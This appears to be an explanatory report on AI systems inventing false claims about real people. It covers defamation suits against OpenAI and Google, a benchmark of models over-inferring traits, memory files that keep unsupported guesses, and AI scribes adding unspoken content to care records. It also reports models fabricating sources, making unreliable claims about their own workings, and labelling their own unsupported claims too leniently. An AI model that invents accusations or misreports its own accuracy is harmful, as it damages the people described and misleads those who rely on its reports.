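| Time | when something was true | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | Sturgeon resigned in February 2023 |
| Location | a place | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | Obama was born in Hawaii |
| Context | the setting of a statement | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from his song |
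| Inference | a conclusion about the person | Robby Starbuck is unfit to raise his children | This is a judgement that the model added |

The reported incidents mostly concern fact, role and relation. Some of the other examples come from research papers or illustrate what could happen.

The taxonomy classifies errors by what is wrong with a statement, not by their cause. An error of time is often a data error, while an error of role is usually a hallucination, as in Bernklau's case, where no source described him as the defendant. One answer can also contain several kinds of error. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, had called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment. A model made Vanel the accused, an error of role, and added the false detail that he had lost his committee posts.

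Models sometimes invent evidence for false claims. The model that accused Turley, a law professor, cited a *Washington Post* article of 21 March 2018 that does not exist. Another model falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a convicted murderer, which led to a complaint about his right to have the error corrected.

### Why reporters, whistleblowers and namesakes are exposed

A court reporter's name appears on articles about many trials, while a defendant's usually appears in the coverage of only one, so a model that learns which words occur together may associate the reporter with crime more strongly than it does any defendant. Only a small part of each article, such as the byline, shows that Bernklau reported the crime rather than committed it. Articles about Hood, a whistleblower, also describe the wrongdoing he reported, and a single verb may be all that separates reporting a bribe from taking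 one. This explanation fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that a strong association can outweigh words that rule it out, but nobody has traced the calculations behind either accusation.

Errors about a person's role are also hard for readers to detect. A reader who searches for Turley and the supposed article will not find it, but a search for Bernklau and one of the crimes leads to real articles with his name on them.

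A model can merge people who share a name, as with the two senators called Grundy. This kind of entity conflation can also happen without a shared name, as a doctor from the Rhineland discovered in 2026. He had been a professor and clinic director at a German university hospital until the end of June. In late August, a colleague told him about the result of entering his name and the word *Freistellung* (suspension from work) in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes its own answers.

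*Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that, according to the answer, the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip and lost his job, and a court had given him a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The answer also included a six-figure severance payment. The events apparently involved another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources did not contain the doctor's name. The search itself may have supplied the connection, because it combined his name with a word that matched the articles, and both men had held senior posts at the hospital. An employer wondering why the doctor had left might well type the same words.

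### Rulings in the United States

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes Walters v. OpenAI as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content. In May 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation.

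Riehl had reasons to doubt the answer. AEI, a US think tank, reports that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl also sat on the foundation's board. Within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had not shown negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he would also have had to prove "actual malice", which in US law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025)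 notes that this requires clear and convincing evidence. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

The law professor Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to be much of a guide to future ones. Walters did not even challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. Goldman also sees a problem with using industry practice as the standard of care, because OpenAI is large enough to set that standard itself.

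#### Starbuck's suit against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, after settling a similar dispute with Meta. His complaint lists 22 outputs by Google's models between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Some mentioned a nonexistent ex-wife. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google's spokesperson replied that the issues mostly concerned errors by its earlier chatbot Bard that the company had dealt with in 2023. This does not explain the listed outputs, which all date from 2025.

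In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She did not find that Google defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware court must accept the complaint's allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show who received the outputs, any actual malice by the company, or any damage to himself. It did not argue that the outputs were true.

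Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had decided that case after evidence had been gathered. She did not yet know what warnings Google had displayed, or to whom. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck said that he had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the listed outputs appeared. Adams had not seen those letters, but if he had identified the same false claims in them, they could help him prove actual malice by showing that Google knew about the claims.

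Other parts of his case rest on the chatbot's statements about itself. According to the complaint, these included statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and had been deliberately engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this unusual way to prove actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but held that she could not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The statements are still weak evidence, because models' descriptions of their own workings are unreliable and the precise user count could easily be another fabrication.

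James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, has brought a similar suit in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it proceed in September 2026. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One answer cited a Wikipedia article that, according to Keene, did not say this. He says he complained several times and Google privately apologised, but an overview mentioned a life sentence again in June 2026. Keene has not proved these allegations, and neither court has decided whether Google is liable.

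### Rulings in Germany

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making several false claims about two publishing companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. A search for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overviews also linked the publishers to companies that ran subscription traps.

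PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the court's reasons in case 26 O 869/26 in detail. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and the first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after somebody has notified it of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, but the Munich judges regarded the overviews as Google's own statements. An overview evaluates search results and gives a newly worded answer, which in this case contained claims that appeared in no source.

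The court also reasoned that the publishers might have no effective legal protection under the older rule, which made Google responsible only for removing obvious violations. They could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claims. The court accepted that the internet would be unusable without search engines, but not that it needs AI Overviews, since ordinary links already help people find information.

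The court rejected part of the publishers' case. It did not bar the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because it did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Another statement they objected to did not appear in either overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal and that the ruling was not final.

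The Munich case concerned companies, but a court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to the case of the doctor from the Rhineland. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor asked Google to delete the answer on the day he learned of it. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after a lawyer's letter in September. On 24 September 2026, the court prohibited three versions of the text in an interim order (case 8 O 268/26). The doctor had sworn that the claims were untrue, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had involved somebody else.

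The Aachen judges held that Google could easily have checked the answer. They wrote that if the company had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI, the output would have identified the statements as false. This is a poor test, since AI assistants sometimes change a correct answer when someone objects to it. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have been more reliable, because none of them named the doctor.

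Other German courts have considered similar questions under different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* mentions a Hamburg ruling from September 2025 that applied personality rights to a statement invented by a chatbot. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could break competition law, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm ruled in an unfair competition case about a cosmetic clinic's website chatbot and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. An appeal could clarify who is responsible for a chatbot's statements, although the case is not about defamation.

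### Should the company be liable?

OpenAI's main defence in the Walters case was that it had warned its users. Its court filing, available from Law360, quotes a notice below the text box saying that ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people. The terms of use also required users to check the output before publishing it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters compared this to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not". Goldman argues that if such notices are always enough, no suit of this kind can succeed.

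The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. The overviews contained no sign that they were unreliable, and German press law takes account of casual readers who accept a self-contained statement without looking further. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link. Warnings may still matter when they are as specific as those Riehl received, which stated that ChatGPT could not read the document he asked about. That is a much better reason for disbelief than a general notice on the screen. But even a specific warning does not protect the person described from the effect on readers who ignore it.

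Proving harm is another obstacle. Walters admitted that he had no proof of harm, so his case is a poor guide to what happens when someone loses a job because of a false answer. Such a loss can be hard to prove, because an employer who reads the answer may never tell the person why they didn't get an offer. Starbuck says that two people asked him about accusations they had seen, but his lawyer conceded that finding and questioning them could be a problem. Adams accepted Starbuck's emotional distress as enough harm for the suit to continue. The plaintiffs in Munich and Aachen wanted the statements to stop and did not ask for compensation.

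The best argument against liability is that a developer is not negligent merely because it knows, as every developer does, that its model will make mistakes. Cason reasoned that otherwise OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without being liable for every false statement, however much care it took. This is persuasive for the first false answer about someone, which the company could hardly have foreseen, but less so once the company has received a complaint that identifies the statement and explains what is wrong with it. Google was in that position in Aachen and, if the allegations are true, in the Starbuck and Keene cases.

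Part of the difference between the American and German rulings comes from what the plaintiffs sought. A German court can order someone to stop violating another person's rights without proof of fault, which Walters needed to show. It might therefore order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from repeating the embezzlement claim without awarding Walters any money for the original answer.

If a company risks a fine for a false statement but nothing for silence, liability may also lead it to block the person's name. Magnussen and Böhme expect that cautious operators may prefer giving no information about a person to giving faulty information. That may be a relief for a private individual, but Bernklau depends on readers being able to find his articles. An order against specific false statements, like the one in Munich, still allows a correct answer. Some later overviews did distinguish the publishers from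 the dubious company, according to an English translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026).

### What the cases can prove

These cases show that models have made serious false accusations against identifiable people, and that some of the accusations continued after a complaint, but they don't show how often this happens. Magnussen and Böhme found that many of the documented cases involved a legal complaint or a complaint to the provider. Such a collection leaves out people who never learned what a model said about them. The doctor found out only because a colleague told him. The collection probably also overrepresents criminal accusations relative to smaller errors, such as a wrong birthplace, because people rarely go to court over those.

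The collection also overrepresents people with a public presence. Walters, Starbuck and Bernklau all work in or with the media, so they are more likely to hear about a false answer and to attract attention when they object. This makes it hard to tell whether models make more errors about such people or whether those errors are more likely to become known. The byline explanation gives a reason to expect more errors about court reporters, but nobody has compared a sample of them with people in other occupations.

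An answer may also not reappear when somebody tries to confirm it. In a case about perfume imitations, LG Berlin II (2026) noted that answers from Google's AI features cannot be repeated with certainty. A screenshot proves that an accusation appeared once, but not how many people saw it, and failing to reproduce the answer does not prove that nobody else did.

Magnussen and Böhme propose a database where users could report false statements about people, and a separate benchmark to measure the errors that models introduce. The database would probably reveal kinds of error missing from their taxonomy, but it would not give an error rate, because people would have little reason to report correct answers.

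## How does an invention become part of someone's profile?

The doctor from the Rhineland could object to Google's answer because a colleague happened to see it. Most people never see what software has written about them in a stored note, such as an assistant's memory or a draft for a social worker's files. An unsupported claim in such a note can outlast the conversation it came from and reach readers who have no reason to question it. Researchers have studied how readily models add unsupported details about a person and how those details get into official records.

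### From three facts to a character

*MirageBench*, the benchmark used in *The Personalization Mirage*, measures over-inference, which means attributing traits to a person beyond what the evidence supports. It consists of 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies and living situation. The models are given only three facts about each user. For example, Alex Chen works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. Alex's profile also includes cooking Italian food and reading science fiction, but the models are not given these facts.

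Twelve models performed six tasks for the users. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend trip, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home and guessed what stresses the user most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge, extracting 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorting them into four classes.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | Average share |
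|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | restates one of the facts | The user enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | one common-sense step from the facts | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | an association with a group or occupation | A software engineer's home has a modern design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | nothing in the facts | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

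Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference. Together they made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

The judge classified each claim using only the three facts, so these percentages are not error rates. "A modern home" would count as a stereotype even if Alex had one. Only the false claims are hallucinations as defined earlier. An unsupported but true claim is still a problem in a profile, because nobody can tell it from a false one without asking the person.

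Models over-inferred at a rate of 37.0% for users who defied expectations, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds, compared with 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 43.9% for neutral users. An unusual fact probably makes the standard assumptions less likely, but only if the user has mentioned it.

### Does the test ask for invention?

The rate also varied widely between tasks, from 27.0% to 57.8% (the abstract gives the upper figure as 59%).

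| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend trip | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Some of these tasks arguably ask the model to invent things. A user who asks "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" wants a guess, and a friend who knew only three facts about the user would guess too. The instructions also told the models to be specific and personalised. The researchers accept that their figures are an upper bound for tasks that presuppose certain claims.

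This is a good objection to the highest figure. It is weaker for the birthday gift, where over a quarter of the claims had no proper basis even though a model can recommend a chalk bag to a climber without inventing anything. The letter of recommendation is a different case because, although the user asked for a convincing letter, an employer who reads that the applicant "mentored junior colleagues" would take it as testimony.

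The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, is another possible weakness because it comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a different judge. They asked one person to label 400 claims without seeing the judge's decisions, and the two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95.0% of cases. In 14 of the 20 disagreements, the person labelled the claim as over-inference and the judge did not. Extrapolating the person's labels to all the claims would raise the overall rate to roughly 45%, so the judge's labels do not seem to have inflated it. But both followed the same rules, and a second person might distinguish reasonable inferences from stereotypes differently.

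### Can a model check its own claims?

Models were much more careful when asked directly to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims they listed incorrect. It therefore seems sensible to have a model review its claims about a user before storing them.

To test this, the researchers had each model sort the claims in its own answers into the same four classes. The models that labelled the least over-inference in their own answers tended to have the most according to the judge. Qwen3-8B's own labels gave a rate of 13.0%, while the judge's gave 48.7%, the highest of any model. Kimi K2.5's own labels gave 58.2%, and the judge's gave 43.1%. The researchers suspect that some models label their own claims more strictly than other models do.

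The evidence for this pattern is weak. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the published figures give a correlation of only −0.33. The models and the judge also extracted different claims. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per answer in its own work, while the judge found 12.

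The result is still a good reason not to choose a model just because it reports few unsupported claims in its own answers. A model's review of its answers was more useful for comparing them. It distinguished answers with more over-inference from those with less, with an AUROC from 0.58 to 0.83 depending on the model. A developer could use the review to decide which answers need an outside check.

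### What a memory feature keeps

An assistant with long-term memory can carry a guess from one conversation into the next. A small pilot simulated eight rounds of conversation with two of the invented users. After each message, the model updated a memory file with separate fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

On average, GPT-5.5's file grew from 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and GLM-5.1's reached 121.5. GPT-5.4 nano's file stayed at about 15 because the model replaced most entries every round.

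GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4% of its entries per round. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. Both statements could be true if the user knew big cities only from work. However, the researchers found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it.

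Two users are far too few for a reliable growth rate, and the instructions encouraged growth by telling the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The counts include every attribute the models inferred, whether or not it was true. The lack of corrections is more informative than the growth, because the instructions allowed the models to delete contradicted entries. But nobody has shown that commercial memory features, which may use different instructions, behave the same way.

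The researchers recommend labelling every stored item as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence or generated without evidence. Otherwise, the system may treat a guess as something the user said in a later conversation. They also cite work by Bensal and colleagues in which compressing conversations for storage preserved misconceptions but discarded the context that clarified them.

### Notes of real conversations

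Social workers increasingly use tools that record and transcribe a conversation, then draft an official document from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the effects of AI on society, examined these tools in *Scribe and Prejudice* (February 2026). The report warns that they create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" (quoted on the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* page).

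Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with managers and technical experts. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

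One social worker found signs of suicidal thoughts in an AI-generated record of a conversation in which nobody had discussed them. The social worker deleted the passage before the record entered the council's system. Others reported wrong names and language about children that one of them called horrific. Some documents mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when what mattered was that a child's parents were arguing intensely. Such a document may mislead even if every sentence in it is true, as in the summaries that played down women's care needs.

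The people interviewed were nevertheless enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, although others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Some could work ordinary hours for the first time in years, and neurodivergent staff found the workload more manageable. Social workers also felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. The people in their care can also benefit, for example when a social worker has time to ask a child about school.

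Nobody knows how often the tools make mistakes in social care. Councils mostly evaluate the time saved. For instance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon reduced the time needed to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, but it gives no error rate. Interviews can't establish an error rate either. Bruff reported that the social workers were confident of catching the errors in their own records but had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' records, so some of that confidence is presumably misplaced.

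A fair assessment would also need an error rate for notes written without AI. Parker (2026), who also works at the institute, points out in *Scribe and prejudice?* that AI records may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. Parker adds that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare in accuracy or bias.

Similar problems have appeared in medicine. In August 2026, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write notes, had recorded wrong drug names and diagnoses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 such tools are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. Guillaud (2026) notes in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that patients often spot the errors themselves.

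In the United States, a therapist complained on a professional forum that an AI-generated note mentioned past child sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced (quoted in ClearHealthCosts, 2025). This is a single unverified report, but it resembles the case of the invented suicidal thoughts. A model may add abuse or suicidal thoughts because therapy notes and care assessments often discuss them, just as it adds leadership skills to a letter of recommendation because such letters often mention them.

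### Text from silence

Inventions can also arise before the summary, when software turns speech into text. Much of the research concerns Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

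Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This puts people who speak haltingly at greater risk, including people with aphasia and perhaps anyone who struggles to talk about something painful.

Newer tests often use recordings without speech, so every word the model produces is an invention. The same paper reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues. The figure was 86.88% in a test by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), who reduced it to 27.33% by steering the model's activations (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*).

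Speech models other than Whisper also have this fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of noise-only files, while the paper's own model did so for 4.5%. The results depend heavily on which sounds the researchers choose, and none of them measures how often the models make errors in ordinary conversations, which consist mostly of speech.

Many of the inventions, such as repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles, are also easy to recognise. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collects the most common ones in a "Bag of Hallucinations" so that software can delete them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can also recognise most inventions in recordings of speech. A reviewer seems likely to recognise a stray subtitle, but less likely to recognise an invented but plausible sentence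 about the speaker's health, especially if the reviewer wasn't present when the speech was recorded. A list of common phrases would not catch such a sentence either.

Developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on its inventions as data errors. However, one of these models, Distil-Whisper, invents less on long recordings than Whisper itself, according to a finding cited in *Calm-Whisper*. It is unclear whether speech recognition caused the false report of suicidal ideation. Bruff did not identify the stage at which it arose, and the model that drafted the document could have added it to an accurate transcript.

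### How a stored claim loses its doubt

Suppose Tomas V., the fictional clerk, tells a social worker that he has slept badly since his employer cut his hours, and then pauses for a long time. An invented sentence could pass through several documents:

| Document | Wording | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft summary | Tomas described poor sleep and thoughts of ending his life. | his actual words, the pause and the model's uncertainty |
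| Case record | Tomas disclosed suicidal ideation at assessment. | the fact that software wrote the original sentence |
| Referral to another service | Known history of suicidal ideation. | the date and the source |

The tool first loses information when the model writes the sentence, because it saves the words but not how probable they were, so the sentence looks as certain as Tomas's date of birth.

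The second loss happens when a social worker approves the draft. Some spend an hour checking it, while others skim it for a few minutes and paste it into the case system. Either way, it becomes a professional's record, and later readers may assume that the social worker heard Tomas say the words it attributes to him. *Scribe and Prejudice* recommends making AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, which would at least show later readers that AI generated the text, though not which sentence is wrong.

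The original recording could show whether a transcript is accurate, but it may no longer exist. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. If a parent in a care case then denies having said something, the court cannot listen to the conversation. The missing audio could also help someone who falsely disputes an accurate record. Keeping all recordings would create a large store of very private conversations, so JUSTICE wants courts, social workers and people affected by care decisions to help set the rules. Court documents already frequently contain AI-generated text, partly from social workers' transcription tools, according to an April 2026 lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

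Copying removes more context. The referral and the case record might look like two separate pieces of evidence about Tomas, although both come from the same sentence. People also drop caveats when they repeat a claim, even when they are writing about this problem. Bruff described one false passage that a social worker deleted before filing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the risks by the charity CARE, describes this as erroneous warnings appearing in official records "in some cases".

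Even if errors are rare, the chance that a file contains one grows with its length. If one meeting summary in 100 contained an error that nobody caught, and these errors were independent, someone with 50 recorded meetings would have about a 40% chance of having at least one such error on file.

Once the sentence about Tomas is in his file, another model may use the file to summarise his history or assess his needs. The sentence began as a hallucination, but the second model would be repeating a data error, and that error is as hard to detect as the accusation from the misprinted news article.

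## What happens to people when decisions rest on faulty profiles?

The false sentence in Tomas's file matters most when somebody uses it to decide whether to pay him a benefit, offer him a job or investigate him. The best-documented harm from faulty automated decisions comes from benefit systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan that predate today's generative models. Their errors were mostly systematic, and became systemic because the agencies built them into their procedures. None was a hallucination, because none of the systems generated statements the way a language model does. There is less evidence about generative AI in such decisions, and it consists mostly of error rates and lawsuits, along with one police case that several official bodies have examined.

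### Debts that people did not owe

#### Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. This method, income averaging, works only for people who earn the same amount all year.

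Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Income per fortnight after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefits | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights out of work, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total of A$26,000 and the person's reports are both correct, yet the comparison suggests that the person hid A$13,000. The Federal Court of Australia noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many benefit recipients have casual or intermittent work, so this problem should have been obvious to the scheme's designers.

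Officials made people explain discrepancies instead of investigating them, and anyone who failed to do so was held to owe a debt. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

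Some people went without food. Group members told the court in 2021 about anxiety, suicidal thoughts and the shame of being called welfare cheats. Justice Beach wrote in 2026 of many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement therefore also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

Official views of the Robodebt scheme became harsher as evidence emerged. In 2021, the court called it a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed and a body to audit them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was a "crude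 and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Beach found that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years, despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing a Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four.

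The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. It paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs, under a 2021 settlement. The court replaced that settlement in June 2026 with one that adds A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. If all of them qualify, the compensation will average about A$3,500 each after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation.

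AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that compensation payments to robodebt victims are due before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended. In September, parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then applied the rules so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused payment plans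 to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Affected parents can receive at least €30,000 and have certain debts cancelled, but many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

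The model was only one cause of the affair. It influenced whom officials checked, but people made and enforced the rule that turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. Officials also accused some groups of parents without using the model, because the parents were clients of a childcare agency under suspicion. A more accurate model would have put fewer innocent families through this process, but the process would still have been unfair.

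#### Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013 and used it to make fraud findings without human review until 2015. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread a worker's income evenly over a period and flag differences from the worker's reports as suspicious. The agency then sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

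The state later reviewed these findings. Of 40,195 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played a part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. Michigan refunded about $21 million. After its highest court allowed the victims to sue for damages, the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

Michigan and Australia both assigned debts to people who did not respond. Errors that one phone call to an employer would have corrected became final because people had moved house, no longer had their payslips or did not understand the letter.

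### Why most of the people a system flags may be innocent

When few statements are false, most of a hallucination detector's alarms can be wrong. Likewise, when few people commit fraud, a fraud detection system can flag mostly innocent people, even if its data are correct and it works as designed. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. If the system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent, it flags 900 people who committed fraud and 4,950 who did not.

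| | Claimants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 1,000 | 900 |
| Innocent | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

About 85% of the flagged people are innocent (4,950 of 5,850). The system still classifies 95% of all claimants correctly, so an agency could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

If b is the share of claimants who commit fraud, s the share of fraud that the system catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the innocent share of those flagged is

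(1 − b) × f ÷ [(1 − b) × f + b × s]

The rarer fraud is, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. If 10% of claimants committed fraud, a third of the flagged people would be innocent. At 1%, most flags would be correct only if the system flagged fewer than about 0.9% of innocent claimants.

The harm depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If officials check all 5,850 flagged claims, they find 900 cases of fraud, which may well be worth the effort. The innocent claimants lose little if the check is a quick look at their payslips. But if the agency stops payments or demands money as soon as a claim is flagged, it harms 4,950 people who did nothing wrong. If irregular earnings cause the false flags, many of the same people will be wrongly flagged every year.

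### Generative AI in asylum cases

The UK has tested language models in asylum decisions, where an error can send someone back to face persecution. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and another that searches for government information about the applicant's country.

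Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This error rate does not measure harm, because those cases continued without the summaries. It is also not a hallucination rate, because the evaluation does not separate invented details from omissions. An omission could matter just as much, for instance if a summary left out the threat that made an applicant flee.

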